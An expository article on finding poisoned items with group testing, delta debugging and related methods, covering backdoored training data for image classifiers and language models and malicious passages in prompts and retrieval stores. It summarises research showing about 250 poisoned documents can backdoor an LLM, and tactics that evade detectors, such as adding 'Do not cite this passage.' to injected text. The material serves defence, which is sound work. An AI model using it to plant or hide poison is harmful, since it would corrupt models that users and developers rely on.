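Inclusion tests can still find a pair efficiently if adding items never makes the failure disappear, a property called monotonicity. The searcher puts the items in any order and uses halving to find the shortest opening stretch that fails. The last item of that stretch is necessary, because the stretch doesn't fail without it. The searcher then keeps this item in every pool and looks for the shortest opening stretch that fails together with it. The last item of the new stretch is also necessary, and the search continues until the kept items fail by themselves.

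Each item takes at most ⌈log2 n⌉ halvings and one test of the kept items, so finding a set of r items takes at most

r(⌈log2 n⌉ + 1)

tests. For a pair in a store of a million, that is 42 tests. The counting bound is 39, and testing every pair separately would take about 500 billion tests.

The result is one set that causes the failure, and there may be others. Suppose that A and B cause the failure together, and so do C and D. Testing items one at a time then finds none of them, since no item causes the failure alone and removing any one leaves a complete pair. Neither inclusion tests nor removal tests obey the OR rule here, because an inclusion test is positive only if the pool contains a whole pair, and a removal test is positive only if the pool contains at least one item from each pair.

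Aldridge and colleagues call the general problem complex group testing, where a test is positive if the pool contains every item of at least one set from an unknown list. If the sets don't overlap, the searcher can find one set, remove it and search again. Finding two pairs in a million items this way takes at most 86 tests, including a test of the remainder after each removal. Overlapping pairs are harder, because removing A and B also hides the pair A and C. Angluin and Chen's method works for pairs whether or not they overlap, and needs a number of tests proportional to log n for each pair.

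### When any few of the poisoned items are enough

The failure may also need a certain number of poisoned items, no matter which ones. Suppose that any m of the k poisoned items cause it. An inclusion test is then positive if the pool contains at least m of them. A removal test is positive if fewer than m remain, which means that the pool contains at least

k − m + 1.

Suppose the store holds k poisoned items and any m of them together cause the failure. Inclusion tests follow the OR rule only when m = 1, and removal tests only when m = k. If any two of three poisoned items cause the failure, for example, a pool must contain at least two of them for either kind of test to give a positive result. Poisoned training examples may behave like this if a model has to learn from several of them before its behaviour changes.

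Researchers call this threshold group testing. With adaptive testing, it need not take more tests than the ordinary problem. Suppose a million items include ten poisoned ones, and any four of the ten together cause the failure. The searcher first finds a set of four as above, in at most 84 tests. They then keep three of the four in every pool, so that one more poisoned item is enough for a positive result. This restores the OR rule, and repeated halving finds the other six in at most 127 tests. The total is 211, the same as for repeated halving when each item works alone. The searcher doesn't need to know the threshold beforehand, because it equals the size of the first set. Searching for each set of four separately would take many more tests, since ten items contain 210 such sets.

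With pools fixed in advance, the number of tests also grows in proportion to k log(n/k). *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Threshold Group Testing* (2026) proves that, for random designs that put every item in the same number of pools, any decoding rule almost certainly fails if the number of tests is below a certain constant times k log(n/k). Coja-Oghlan, Krieg and Scheftelowitsch (2026) present an efficient method in *Algorithms for Threshold Group Testing* that matches the minimum for those designs by using a more structured arrangement of pools.

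Poisoned items are harder to identify when the threshold is blurred. In a model by Damaschke, a test is always negative with up to ℓ poisoned items and always positive with at least u, but with any number in between, the result can be either. Let g = u − ℓ − 1 be the count of numbers in between. When g is above zero, exact recovery is impossible, but the searcher can still identify the poisoned items with at most g false positives and g false negatives.

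The threshold can also be a proportion of the pool, as in a model that Aldridge and colleagues describe. If a pool fails only when at least a fifth of its passages are poisoned, one poisoned passage is enough in a pool of five but not in a pool of ten. Adding clean passages can then remove the failure, so monotonicity no longer holds, and a search that starts with large pools may find nothing.

#### Choosing the threshold for each test

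Tran, McMorrow and Scarlett (2026), in *Group Testing with Selectable Thresholds*, studied what a searcher gains by choosing a separate threshold for each test. The counting bound still applies, so adaptive searches, which already come close to it, gain little. Choosing thresholds helps more when the pools are fixed and so many items are poisoned that they hide one another, as with item 7 in the earlier example with five pools.

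Their method first uses ordinary tests to find nearly all of the poisoned items. It then tests further pools at several thresholds each, which reveals how many poisoned items each pool contains. Subtracting the ones already found shows whether any were missed. All these tests can run in one round, because only the decoding has two steps. With no limit on the threshold, the method matches the counting bound to leading order when k grows as n^θ for any θ below 1, whereas ordinary fixed pools match it only for θ up to about 0.409. With a maximum threshold γ, the shortfall in the rate shrinks roughly as 1/√γ.

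The method that reaches these rates needs too much computation to be practical. Tran and colleagues also describe a faster version, based on COMP and DD, that still beats the limit for ordinary fixed pools when poisoned items are common enough.

They had in mind a measuring device with adjustable sensitivity. In a learned system, a searcher who already knows some poisoned items can get a similar effect by adding them to every pool. If the failure normally needs m poisoned items, adding j known ones lowers the threshold to m − j.

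### Items that suppress the failure

An inhibitor is an item that prevents a positive result. In the simplest model, which Aldridge and colleagues attribute to Farach and others, a test is positive if the pool contains at least one poisoned item and no inhibitors. In a retrieval database, a passage that names the real chief executive of OpenAI might act as an inhibitor if it stops the language model from repeating the false name in a poisoned passage.

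A single inhibitor can make the whole store test negative, so the usual first test would end the search immediately. The searcher has to start with random pools. If a store of a million items contains ten poisoned items and one inhibitor, a random half tests positive about half the time. A positive pool can't contain an inhibitor, so the OR rule holds inside it and repeated halving finds a poisoned item. The searcher then adds this item to every pool. Now a pool tests negative exactly when it contains an inhibitor, so repeated halving can find the inhibitors too. Once the searcher has removed them, the usual search finds the remaining poisoned items. The whole search takes about 233 tests, 22 more than without the inhibitor.

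The more inhibitors there are, the smaller the first pools should be. With 100 inhibitors, the best pool size is about 9,500 items, and only one in 29 of these pools tests positive. Each inhibitor also takes up to 21 tests to find. If the searcher only wants to remove the poison, searching within pools that happen to be free of inhibitors may take fewer tests.

In *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, Zeller describes a search for inhibitors. A C program crashed the GNU compiler, but not when he switched on all 31 of the compiler's listed optimization options. After seven tests, he found one option that prevented the crash. With that option left out, the other 30 still prevented it, and he found a second after seven more tests. The remaining 29 had no effect. Either option was enough to prevent the crash, so he would have missed the second if he had stopped at the first.

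### Delta debugging

A searcher can use delta debugging without knowing how the items interact. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) describes it as a way to shrink an input that crashes a program. The searcher starts with a set of items that fails and divides it into two parts.

1. Test each part alone. If one fails, discard everything else, divide that part in two, and start again.
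2. If no part fails, test the set with each part left out in turn. If the failure persists, discard the part left out and go back to step 1 with the remaining parts.
3. If neither step removes anything, divide the set into twice as many parts, or into single items if there aren't enough, and go back to step 1.
4. Stop when the parts are single items and the failure disappears whichever one is left out.

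Step 1 uses inclusion tests and step 2 uses removal tests, so the method can make progress in both existence and unanimity games.

*Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (Tao and Xue, 2025) gives the example of an eight-line C program that prints a wrong number because of an error in line 8 and won't compile without line 1. The failure therefore needs both lines. The table leaves out tests that the method has already run.

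| Test | Lines present | Failure? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4 | no | |
| 2 | 5–8 | no | Divide into four parts |
| 3 | 1, 2 | no | |
| 4 | 3, 4 | no | |
| 5 | 5, 6 | no | |
| 6 | 7, 8 | no | No part fails alone |
| 7 | 3–8 | no | Lines 1 and 2 have to stay for now |
| 8 | 1, 2, 5–8 | yes | Discard 3 and 4 |
| 9 | 1, 2, 7, 8 | yes | Discard 5 and 6; then divide into single lines |
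| 10 | 1 | no | |
| 11 | 2 | no | |
| 12 | 7 | no | |
| 13 | 8 | no | No line fails alone |
| 14 | 2, 7, 8 | no | Line 1 is necessary |
| 15 | 1, 7, 8 | yes | Discard 2 |
| 16 | 1, 8 | yes | Discard 7 |

Lines 1 and 8 remain. Neither fails alone, so the search stops after 16 different tests. If it did not record earlier results, it would run 28 tests. The search by opening stretches needs seven tests for the same pair, but it relies on monotonicity.

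#### Best and worst cases

If a single item causes the failure and every set containing it fails, delta debugging works like binary splitting and takes at most 2 log2 n tests, or about 40 for a million items. The worst case is n² + 3n. This happens if every test is inconclusive until the parts are single items, which takes up to

2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2n ≈ 4n

tests, and the method then manages to remove only one item at a time, always the last one it tries. This second phase takes

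2(n − 1) + 2(n − 2) + … + 2 = n² − n

tests. For a million items, the total is about 10^12.

Real searches are usually much closer to the best case. When printing a web page of 896 lines crashed the Mozilla browser, Zeller's program took 57 tests to find a single line that caused the crash, compared with about 805,000 in the worst case. The search takes longer if many items are necessary to cause the failure. The C program that crashed the compiler had 755 characters, and reducing it to the 77 that had to stay took 733 tests.

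The last few items can take the most tests to remove. One random input of a million characters crashed a program called FLEX. The first 494 tests cut it to 2,122 characters, but removing one more character took over 10,000 further tests. Someone looking for poison could stop before that last stage and read what remains.

#### Why the result may not be the smallest

Delta debugging guarantees that leaving out any single item of the result makes the failure disappear. Zeller and Hildebrandt call such a set 1-minimal. The failure may still remain if two items are left out at once. For example, deleting only one of a pair of brackets usually prevents a computer program from compiling, while deleting both may leave the failure intact. Checking every subset would rule this out, but a result of 20 items has more than a million subsets, compared with 20 ways of leaving out one item.

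Under monotonicity, a 1-minimal set contains no smaller failing set. Any smaller subset lacks at least one item, so it lies inside a set that has already passed the test. But the store may contain a smaller failing set elsewhere. Suppose A and B cause the failure only together, and C causes it alone. The search returns A and B if it tests the half containing them first.

The result may also cause a different failure from the original one. Zeller ran some of his experiments accepting any crash, then repeated them accepting only crashes at the same place in the program as the original. Under the stricter test, the result for one 10,000-character input was 393 characters long instead of 3. A searcher investigating the answer "Tim Cook" should likewise count only that answer as a failure.

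#### Estimating whether monotonicity holds

Tao and Xue list monotonicity and "unambiguity" among the assumptions behind delta debugging. Unambiguity means that if two sets fail, the set of items they share also fails. Together, the assumptions describe a unanimity game, because the set of items common to all failing sets must fail under unambiguity, and every set that contains it must then fail under monotonicity. Inhibitors violate monotonicity, and duplicates violate unambiguity because A and B each fail alone but have nothing in common.

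If monotonicity holds, the searcher can skip many tests. In the eight-line example, the results of tests 1 and 2 imply those of tests 3 to 6 and 10 to 13, so half of the 16 tests are unnecessary. If monotonicity doesn't hold, the searcher could miss a smaller cause by skipping them.

Tao and Xue's method estimates during the search how far it can rely on monotonicity. It subtracts the number of results that have contradicted the assumption from the number that have agreed with it, then converts the difference into a confidence between 0 and 1. When the next test covers only part of a set that didn't fail, the method skips that test with a probability equal to the confidence.

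When shortening a set of benchmark programs, this method took 59.2% less time than the existing tool Chisel and produced results that were 6.7% smaller. It took 22.0% less time than another tool, ProbDD, and its results were 3.0% smaller. Nobody tried to mislead the method in these tests. A planted inhibitor that appears in few of the early tests would barely lower the confidence, so a searcher who suspects one should probably skip fewer tests.

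### Removing one cause at a time

When poisoned passages duplicate one another, a defender who removes one and still gets the wrong answer may conclude that it was harmless and put it back. Repeating this for each passage can leave all of them in the store. The defender should keep each confirmed cause out, rerun the failing case and search the remaining passages until the failure is gone.

Zeller's web page contained several tags of the kind that crashed Mozilla, and delta debugging returned only one. He noted that programmers could search the rest of the page for other causes, but he expected them to fix the fault first and then test the page again. Fixing the browser makes all the tags harmless at once, but removing a poisoned passage leaves the model just as vulnerable to the next one, so the defender has to keep searching the rest of the store.

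Some poison may remain even after the failure disappears. If any four of ten poisoned items cause the failure, removing four leaves six, and the failure persists. Removing four more leaves two, and the failure disappears, but an attacker can bring it back by adding only two new items. To find the last two, the defender can work on a separate copy of the store, keep three of the removed items in every pool, and search the remaining items. The same method helps with overlapping pairs. After removing A and B, the defender can test each separately with the remaining items to find any other partners.

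Deleting everything the search returns could also remove harmless items. Line 1 of the eight-line program is correct, and the failure depends on it only because nothing compiles without it. Similarly, a false claim may take effect only in combination with a true passage. If the search returns several items, someone has to read them before deciding which to delete.

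## Can pooled tests find poisoned training data?

The most direct pooled test for poisoned training data is to leave out half the data, retrain the model and see whether the failure disappears. This test often misleads. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Goel and others on a simple backdoor, a behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when the input contains a trigger, in this case a small patch in the corner of an image. The backdoor survived when they removed a random half of the poisoned images and retrained, but disappeared when they removed all of them.

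A halving search by removal tests would therefore go wrong at the first step, as it does when poisoned items duplicate one another.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, trained models on random subsets of a poisoned image collection and recorded how strongly each model favoured the attacker's wrong label. Leaving out up to half of the data made no difference. The effect faded as the subsets shrank from about 50% to 10% of the data, and disappeared in very small ones. Inclusion tests therefore also miss the poison once a pool is small enough. This is the threshold model from the previous section, in which any m of the k poisoned items cause the failure.

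### How much poison a language model needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents are needed to attack a language model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and trained most of the larger ones on proportionally more text. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally otherwise.

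The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%.

The number of poisoned examples, not their share, also determined the outcome in two other experiments. In one, the backdoor made a partly trained model switch from English to German. In the other, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model (trained it further on a small set of examples) so that it complied with harmful requests that contained the trigger.

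A small, near-constant k keeps the number of tests low. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest model's training set has about 260 million documents. With 250 poisoned, the counting bound is about 5,350 yes/no tests. The bound for the smallest model's set of about 12 million documents is about 4,240, so the bound is only about a quarter higher for a store more than 20 times as large. If the attacker had to poison 0.1% of the documents, the bound for the larger store would be about three million tests.

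But each of those tests is a training run, and the thousands of runs are a minimum. The threshold makes the search harder. Suppose that 200 poisoned documents are enough and the attacker has planted 500. If the store is split randomly in half, each half holds about 250 of them. Removing either half leaves the backdoor in place, so removal tests come back negative for both. Training on either half alone produces the backdoor, so the searcher can continue with one of them. Splitting that half again leaves about 125 poisoned documents in each part, too few to produce the backdoor.

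The previous section's method for finding a set that acts together works here if the tests are reliable and adding documents never removes the backdoor. Finding a set of 200 documents in a store of 260 million takes at most 200 × 29 = 5,800 training runs, which isn't realistic for a large model.

Some of Souly and colleagues' findings could help reduce the computation each run needs. Since the number of poisoned documents needed hardly depends on model size, a searcher could probably test pools on a small model. Training a 600-million-parameter model takes about a twentieth of the computation of training the 13-billion-parameter one on the same text. This would not work for a backdoor that relies on an ability only the large model has. The searcher could also mix trusted text into every pool, so that a small pool still yields a working model. More clean text didn't hide the poison in these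 experiments, at least when the two were mixed together. Further training on clean text alone slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, so a test should keep the data as close to its original order as possible.

### Searching by source

The searcher can often avoid the threshold by pooling sources instead of documents. If one contractor supplied all the poisoned examples, removing a group of contractors removes either all of the poison or none. The OR rule then holds for both inclusion and removal tests. Repeated halving takes ten fine-tuning runs to find one contractor among 1,000, and 20 training runs to find one website among a million.

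Pooling training data by source depends on good records of where each example came from, and on the attacker using few sources. If two contractors each supply enough poison to cause the failure, removing only one contractor's data won't stop it. If an attacker spreads 250 documents over 250 websites, pooling by website helps very little.

Searching saved copies of a model from different stages of training takes even less compute, because testing them requires no retraining. As with Git, the searcher can repeatedly halve the history to find when the backdoor first appeared. However, the backdoor appears only once the model has been trained on enough poisoned documents, which may be anywhere in the text before that point. The search narrows down their location only if they arrived in one batch.

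### Grouping examples by their effect

In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) tried to gather the poison into the same pools without relying on records. Their method needs the model, its full training data and one failing case. Instead of retraining, it uses unlearning, which adjusts a trained model to remove the influence of certain examples and takes much less computation than training a new one.

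1. Divide the training examples into clusters according to how they affect the model's parameters.
2. Use unlearning to find clusters that the failure doesn't depend on.
3. Discard those clusters as innocent.
4. Divide the remaining examples into new clusters and repeat, until only the examples responsible for the failure are left.

Step 2 is a removal test, and clustering makes it informative. If poisoned examples push the parameters in a similar direction, they fall into the same cluster, so removing that cluster takes out nearly all of them, unlike removing a random half. The searcher needs only a yes or no for each cluster, which is much easier to get than the exact contribution of each example.

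Shan and colleagues tested the method on six kinds of attack in image recognition and malware detection. Precision, the share of flagged examples that were really poisoned, was above 98.4%. Recall, the share of poisoned examples that the method flagged, was above 96.8%. They compared it with influence functions, which estimate the effect of each training example separately. On a simple backdoor in a small image collection, influence functions had precision and recall below 69%. On a much larger collection, the calculation had not finished after 15 days.

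High precision was a design goal because the result may lead to an accusation against whoever supplied the data. Recall can be slightly lower without leaving the backdoor in place. If a search found 96.8% of 250 poisoned documents, it would miss eight, far fewer than the 100 that had no effect in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

Poison Forensics clears many examples with one test, as group testing does, but it lacks group testing's guarantees, which require a reliable test whose result depends only on which items are in the pool. Unlearning only approximates removing the examples, and the clustering may split the poison. If two clusters each contain enough poison to cause the failure, removing either one leaves the failure in place, so a plain removal test clears both and the search discards the poison. The reported results suggest that this rarely happened with the attacks tested, but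 they predate 2025 and don't establish that poisoned documents would form clear clusters in a language model's training data, where each document affects billions of parameters very slightly.

### Random subsets and regression

Lin and colleagues' method is a non-adaptive design, like the random pools in the section on the counting bound, but its results are graded. The searcher trains a model on each of many random subsets of the training set and records a score between 0 and 1 for each model, such as the probability it gives to the attacker's wrong label in the failing case. A regression then estimates how much each example contributed to the scores.

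The quantity it estimates is the average marginal effect of an example i,

AME(i) = average over random subsets S of [U(S with i) − U(S)],

where S doesn't contain i and U is the score of the model trained on the subset. The subsets vary in size, because an example may make a difference only at certain sizes. For each subset, the searcher first draws a probability p and then includes each example with that probability.

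The threshold model shows why the size matters so much. Adding a poisoned item changes the result only if the subset already contains exactly m − 1 of the other k − 1. This has a probability of

C(k − 1, m − 1) p^(m − 1) (1 − p)^(k − m).

Suppose a model is trained on a random fraction p of the store, which contains k poisoned documents, and fails if the number of poisoned documents included reaches a threshold. Averaged over all values of p from 0 to 1, including a given poisoned document raises the chance of failure by 1/k, whatever the threshold. With 250 poisoned documents, that is only 0.4 percentage points. If the threshold is 125 and the searcher uses only subsets of half the store, each document's effect is about 5 percentage points, which is much easier to detect. A searcher could first train a few models on subsets of different sizes to find where the failure starts to appear, and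 then concentrate on that range.

Even so, an ordinary regression would need more models than there are training examples. Lin and colleagues use LASSO, a form of linear regression that sets most of the estimated effects to exactly zero. They prove that the number of models needed for accurate estimates grows only in proportion to k log n, if no more than k examples have an average effect other than zero. (A weaker version of this condition, in which the other effects are merely small, is also enough.)

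Of the methods described here that don't rely on the OR rule, this one comes closest to offering a guarantee like those of group testing. The number of tests it needs grows at the same rate as for COMP, the simple decoding rule for random pools. Its guarantee is weaker than exact recovery, though, because it limits the error in the estimated effects, and small errors matter when the effects are small. Lin and colleagues add a statistical procedure to control the share of clean examples among those flagged. They also extend the method to groups, such as all the data from one user or website, and to the individual examples within those groups.

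The trained models are reusable. If a new failure appears later, the searcher runs the new failing case on the same models and repeats only the regression. This partly solves the problem that a failing case reveals only the poison that contributes to it. Training the models is usually infeasible for a large language model, but more realistic for fine-tuning or small classifiers.

### Splitting by loss

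Another way to avoid training a model for every pool is to watch how quickly a single model learns each example. An example's loss measures how badly the model predicts its label. Models usually learn a simple backdoor faster than the real task, so poisoned examples tend to reach a low loss early. This approach doesn't need a failing case.

HARVEY, a method by Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, uses this to concentrate the poison round by round:

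1. Train a model on all the data for 20 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the data). Treat the half with the lowest loss as suspect.
2. Start a new model and train it on the suspect half. Then make it unlearn the other half, so that it gets better at the backdoor and worse at the real task.
3. Use this model to score the entire training set again, and treat every example with a loss below a fixed cut-off as suspect. Continue training the model on the lower-loss half of the suspects, and repeat for 20 rounds.
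4. Score the final suspects with the model from the first round, which still knows something about the real task, and return those with a high loss to the clean set.
5. Train the final model on the clean set.

The loss is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the example's label. The cut-off is half the maximum loss, so an example is suspect if p is greater than one half.

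Zhao and Wressnegger tested HARVEY on six attacks against image classifiers, mostly with 10% of the images poisoned. It found at least 98.5% of the poisoned images in every test on CIFAR-10 (a standard set of 50,000 small training images) and on a set of 100,000 larger images. Precision ranged from about 50% to 99.5%, so in the worst case it removed about as many clean images as poisoned ones. Afterwards, the trigger worked on fewer than 2% of test images. On CIFAR-10, the whole procedure took 0.95 hours, compared with 0.52 hours for ordinary training.

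HARVEY resembles binary splitting but isn't an instance of it. With 5,000 poisoned images among 50,000, the counting bound is about 23,400 yes/no tests. HARVEY needs only about 20 rounds because each round produces a score for every image instead of a single yes or no. The scores aren't guaranteed to be right, and they are useful only if the model learns the poison faster than most of the clean data. Unlike plain halving, HARVEY scores the whole training set in every round, so a poisoned image that it misses at first can still become suspect later.

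An attacker can try to exploit this assumption by adding many copies of a single clean image, so that the model learns the copies quickly and HARVEY isolates them instead of the poison. When Zhao and Wressnegger simulated this attack, the backdoor still failed at least 97% of the time, but the final model's accuracy fell by one to five percentage points.

Other attacks defeated the method. A later paper, *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026), tested HARVEY on eight attacks, most with 5% of the images poisoned. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor with a smooth pattern spread over the whole image still worked 40% of the time on average, with large differences between runs. Another that put only random pieces of a faint trigger into the training images worked 75% of the time. On a traffic-sign dataset, both worked more than 96% of the time.

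Their new method looks for clean examples instead of poisoned ones. It measures the model's uncertainty about each example after every epoch, averages this over 40 epochs, and keeps the examples with the highest average. In each epoch it also makes the model partly unlearn the uncertain examples, which widens the gap between them and the poison. On CIFAR-10 the method kept about 55% of the images, and on average at most 0.5% of those were poisoned. No attack on CIFAR-10 worked more than 6% of the time on average, and accuracy was about the same as with no defence. The total training time was also about the same, because the final model trains on less data.

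This cleans a training set but doesn't identify which images are poisoned. At 5% poisoning, only about one in nine discarded images is poisoned, so the fact that an image was discarded is no basis for accusing anyone. Finding the poisoned images would require searching the discarded ones by other means.

Both methods become less reliable as poison becomes rarer, because the model learns the backdoor more slowly. Zhao and Wressnegger report that when 1% of the images are poisoned, their new method is slightly more likely to keep some of them, though the attack still worked less than 5% of the time. They also describe a test on text, using a rare word as the trigger for BERT, a small language model from 2018, but 5% of the examples were poisoned. The poison in Souly and colleagues' largest model was about 6,000 times rarer than 1%. Large language models also usually read most of their training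 text only once or a few times, which leaves little opportunity to compare how quickly they learn each document.

### Scoring every example separately

*Δ-Influence* does without pools. It starts from a single failing case, such as an image with a trigger that the model misclassifies, and uses influence functions to score every training example. The influence of a training example on a test example is

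−g_test · H⁻¹ · g_train,

where each g is a gradient, the direction in which the parameters would have to change to increase the loss on that example fastest, and H is a matrix that describes the curvature of the loss. It estimates how training on one example changes the prediction for the other.

Li and colleagues confirmed that these scores are unreliable by themselves. Their method therefore looks at how the scores change:

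1. Calculate the influence of each training example on the failing case.
2. Give the test image a random label, and blur, rotate or recolour it. Calculate the influences again.
3. Repeat step 2 with several different alterations.
4. Flag a training example if its influence drops sharply in nearly all of them.
5. Remove the influence of the flagged examples from the model, for instance by retraining without them.

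The alterations break the connection between the trigger and the attacker's label, so the influence of poisoned examples drops sharply. In one experiment with 125 poisoned images among 50,000, influence dropped for every poisoned image under each alteration shown, while the clean images followed no clear trend. A clean image's influence may drop sharply under one alteration by chance, but it rarely does so under all of them. Requiring a drop under nearly all alterations therefore reduces false positives, much as repeating a noisy test does.

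Li and colleagues poisoned between 0.25% and 1% of the training data, a smaller share than in HARVEY's experiments. They report that their method removed the poison's effect more successfully than five other detection methods in all their tests, which covered three kinds of attack on image classifiers. Retraining without the flagged examples still worked well when some of those examples were clean, but some faster unlearning methods then greatly reduced the model's accuracy.

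Pooling helps less here because a model's gradients provide information about every training example at once. Calculating the gradient for each example takes about as much computation as one pass through the training data. These gradients don't depend on how the searcher alters the test image, so the searcher can calculate them once and reuse them for every alteration. Approximating H takes more computation and makes the scores unreliable. Still, the total computation is closer to that of a few training runs than to the thousands that a search by retraining would need.

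Retraining is then most useful as a final check. Once any of these methods has produced a list of suspects, the searcher can remove them all and train one new model. If the failure persists, the list has missed too much of the poison. Otherwise, the list contains enough of the poison to stop the attack, but many of the other items may be clean. In a store of 260 million documents, flagging one clean document in every thousand would mix the 250 poisoned documents with about 260,000 clean ones. Deleting them all would remove only 0.1% of the training data, but finding out who planted the poison would require a much more precise search.

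## Can they find poisoned text in a prompt, a retrieval database or an agent's memory?

Poisoned text in a prompt is easier to search for than poisoned training data because it doesn't change the model's weights. Removing a passage from the prompt also removes its whole effect, so a test takes one model call instead of a training run. A prompt is also a much smaller store, usually with tens or hundreds of passages. Even testing every passage separately takes little compute, so pooling helps less than it does in a large store.

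### Halving a long prompt

Wang and colleagues designed TracLLM to find the passages in a long prompt that led to a particular output. The user chooses how many passages (K) it reports, and the default is five.

1. Divide the passages in half repeatedly until there are more than K groups.
2. Score each group by its contribution to the output.
3. Keep the K groups with the highest scores and discard the others.
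4. If every remaining group is a single passage, report these passages. Otherwise, halve the larger groups and go back to step 2.

Binary splitting follows one group at a time, while TracLLM follows up to K groups at once. Questions in MuSiQue, one of the test sets, require several facts from Wikipedia paragraphs. Its documents average about 11,200 words, or 112 passages of 100 words. A search of such a document with K = 5 goes as follows.

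| Round | Groups scored | Passages per group | Passages kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 14 | 70 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 35 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 or 4 | 15 to 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 1 or 2 | 5 to 10 |
| 5 | up to 10 | 1 | 5 |

The main score is the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory. The searcher puts the groups in a random order, adds them to the prompt one at a time, and records how much each one raises the probability of the output. The Shapley value of a group G is the average of this increase over all possible orders:

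φ(G) = average of [p(O | groups before G, plus G) − p(O | groups before G)],

where O is the output. This score works in both of the situations that defeat one of the simpler tests. If any one of several passages causes the failure, each of their groups gets credit in the orders where it comes first. If the failure needs all of them, each group gets credit in the orders where it comes last and completes the set.

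Ten groups can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, so TracLLM samples 20 orders. It then averages only the highest 20% of the increases for each group, because a passage that acts jointly with others produces no increase in many of the orders. In one test on poisoned retrieval results, this raised the share of reported passages that were poisoned from 78% to 90%. TracLLM also runs the search two more times, once with inclusion scores and once with removal scores, and gives each passage its highest score from the three searches.

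With TracLLM, the number of model calls grows in proportion to K × e × log n, where e is the number of sampled orders, compared with e × n for calculating the Shapley value of every passage directly. The amount of text the model reads grows in proportion to n with TracLLM and n² with the direct calculation. For a 40,000-word prompt, the direct calculation took 18 times as long as TracLLM.

### What TracLLM guarantees

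Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM reports every passage responsible for an output under three assumptions. First, either any one of the responsible passages is enough to cause the output (an existence game), or all of them are needed together (a unanimity game). Second, K is at least the number of responsible passages. Third, the search uses exact Shapley values, calculated from whether the output appears rather than from its probability.

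A group with no responsible passage never changes the result, so its score is zero. A group that contains one changes the result in at least one order, so its score is positive. At most K groups can have a positive score, and step 3 keeps K groups, so it never discards a responsible passage.

The first assumption leaves out some cases from the section on duplicates and joint action. Suppose any two of three poisoned passages cause the failure, and two of them are in the same group. That group causes the failure by itself, so adding the group with the third passage never changes the result, regardless of the order in which groups are added. The third passage therefore scores zero, and TracLLM may discard it in the first round. Removing the two passages it reports would stop the failure but leave the third in the store.

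Sampling weakens the guarantee too. If r groups contain poison, each order gives all the credit to just one of them, so a particular group gets no credit in e orders with probability

(1 − 1/r)^e.

With five groups, this is about 1% for 20 orders but 33% for five orders. That probably explains why Shapley scoring without halving did poorly when Wang and colleagues limited it to five orders to match TracLLM's running time. They had inserted five copies of a malicious instruction into each document, and 68% of the passages Shapley scoring reported were malicious.

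If an attacker plants more than K passages, the searcher can remove the reported ones, check whether the output persists, and run TracLLM again if it does. With ten malicious instructions in each document, this took 2.11 runs on average and reduced the attack's success rate from 79% to 1%.

### Why testing single passages worked as well

The table adds Shapley scoring, TracLLM and running times to two of the experiments described earlier, in which the attacker planted five malicious texts per question. For Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, the model received 50 retrieved passages.

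| Method | MuSiQue: precision / recall | Seconds | Natural Questions: precision / recall | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each passage alone | 0.94 / 0.77 | 4.2 | 0.87 / 0.87 | 1.8 |
| Removing each passage | 0.17 / 0.13 | 192.1 | 0.24 / 0.24 | 32.5 |
| Shapley values, few orders | 0.68 / 0.55 | 455.9 | 0.82 / 0.82 | 152.2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 / 0.77 | 403.7 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 144.2 |

On MuSiQue, giving the model each passage by itself was as accurate as TracLLM and 96 times faster. Both methods reported five passages, but about six contained part of an instruction because some instructions ran across a passage boundary. This limited the recall they could reach, and both came close to that limit.

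Single inclusion tests are enough here because each planted instruction works alone. They take 112 calls on an average document, and the model reads the document once in total. By a rough count, TracLLM makes about 1,000 calls, in which the model reads some 27,000 passages, nearly all of them to compute Shapley values. With inclusion scores only, TracLLM's halving would take up to 48 calls, but the reduction hardly matters when the whole job takes four seconds.

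TracLLM did better when the attacker planted less text. With a single malicious instruction, it found 93% of the malicious passages, compared with 84% for single inclusion tests. With a single poisoned passage in the retrieval database, the figures were 92% and 78%. Wang and colleagues suspect that TracLLM gains from testing each passage in combination with others. This advantage could matter because a real attacker may well plant only one or two passages.

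They also tested pairs of passages that cause the failure only when both are present. One pair adapted the earlier example about Bob's favourite phrase. In the other, the first passage gave a true fact followed by a false version from an entertainment magazine, and the second told the model to rely on the magazine. The two attacks worked 65% and 75% of the time on GPT-4o-mini. TracLLM found 95% and 91% of the malicious passages, while single inclusion tests found 14% and 36%.

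The experiment doesn't show that a searcher needs Shapley values or halving, because it didn't compare them with removing passages one at a time, which suits passages that cause a failure only in combination. A searcher could test every passage alone, remove the suspects, and run the failing case again. If the failure persists, they could then test removing each passage in turn. At the speeds measured on MuSiQue, both steps would take about 196 seconds, half as long as TracLLM. This method would miss two separate pairs that each cause the failure, but TracLLM's guarantee doesn't cover that case either.

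Asking a language model which passages led to the answer is faster still. GPT-4o did this about as well as TracLLM on Natural Questions, with a precision of 0.88, and better on another question set. But when Wang and colleagues added "Do not cite this passage." to each poisoned text, precision fell to 0.50. Inclusion and removal tests are harder to mislead this way because they measure a passage's effect on the output.

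### Searching for injected instructions

PromptLocate, the detector-based search by Jia and colleagues, starts with text known to contain an injected prompt and runs the binary search described earlier over opening stretches of that text. It doesn't need the model that produced the output, or even a failing case.

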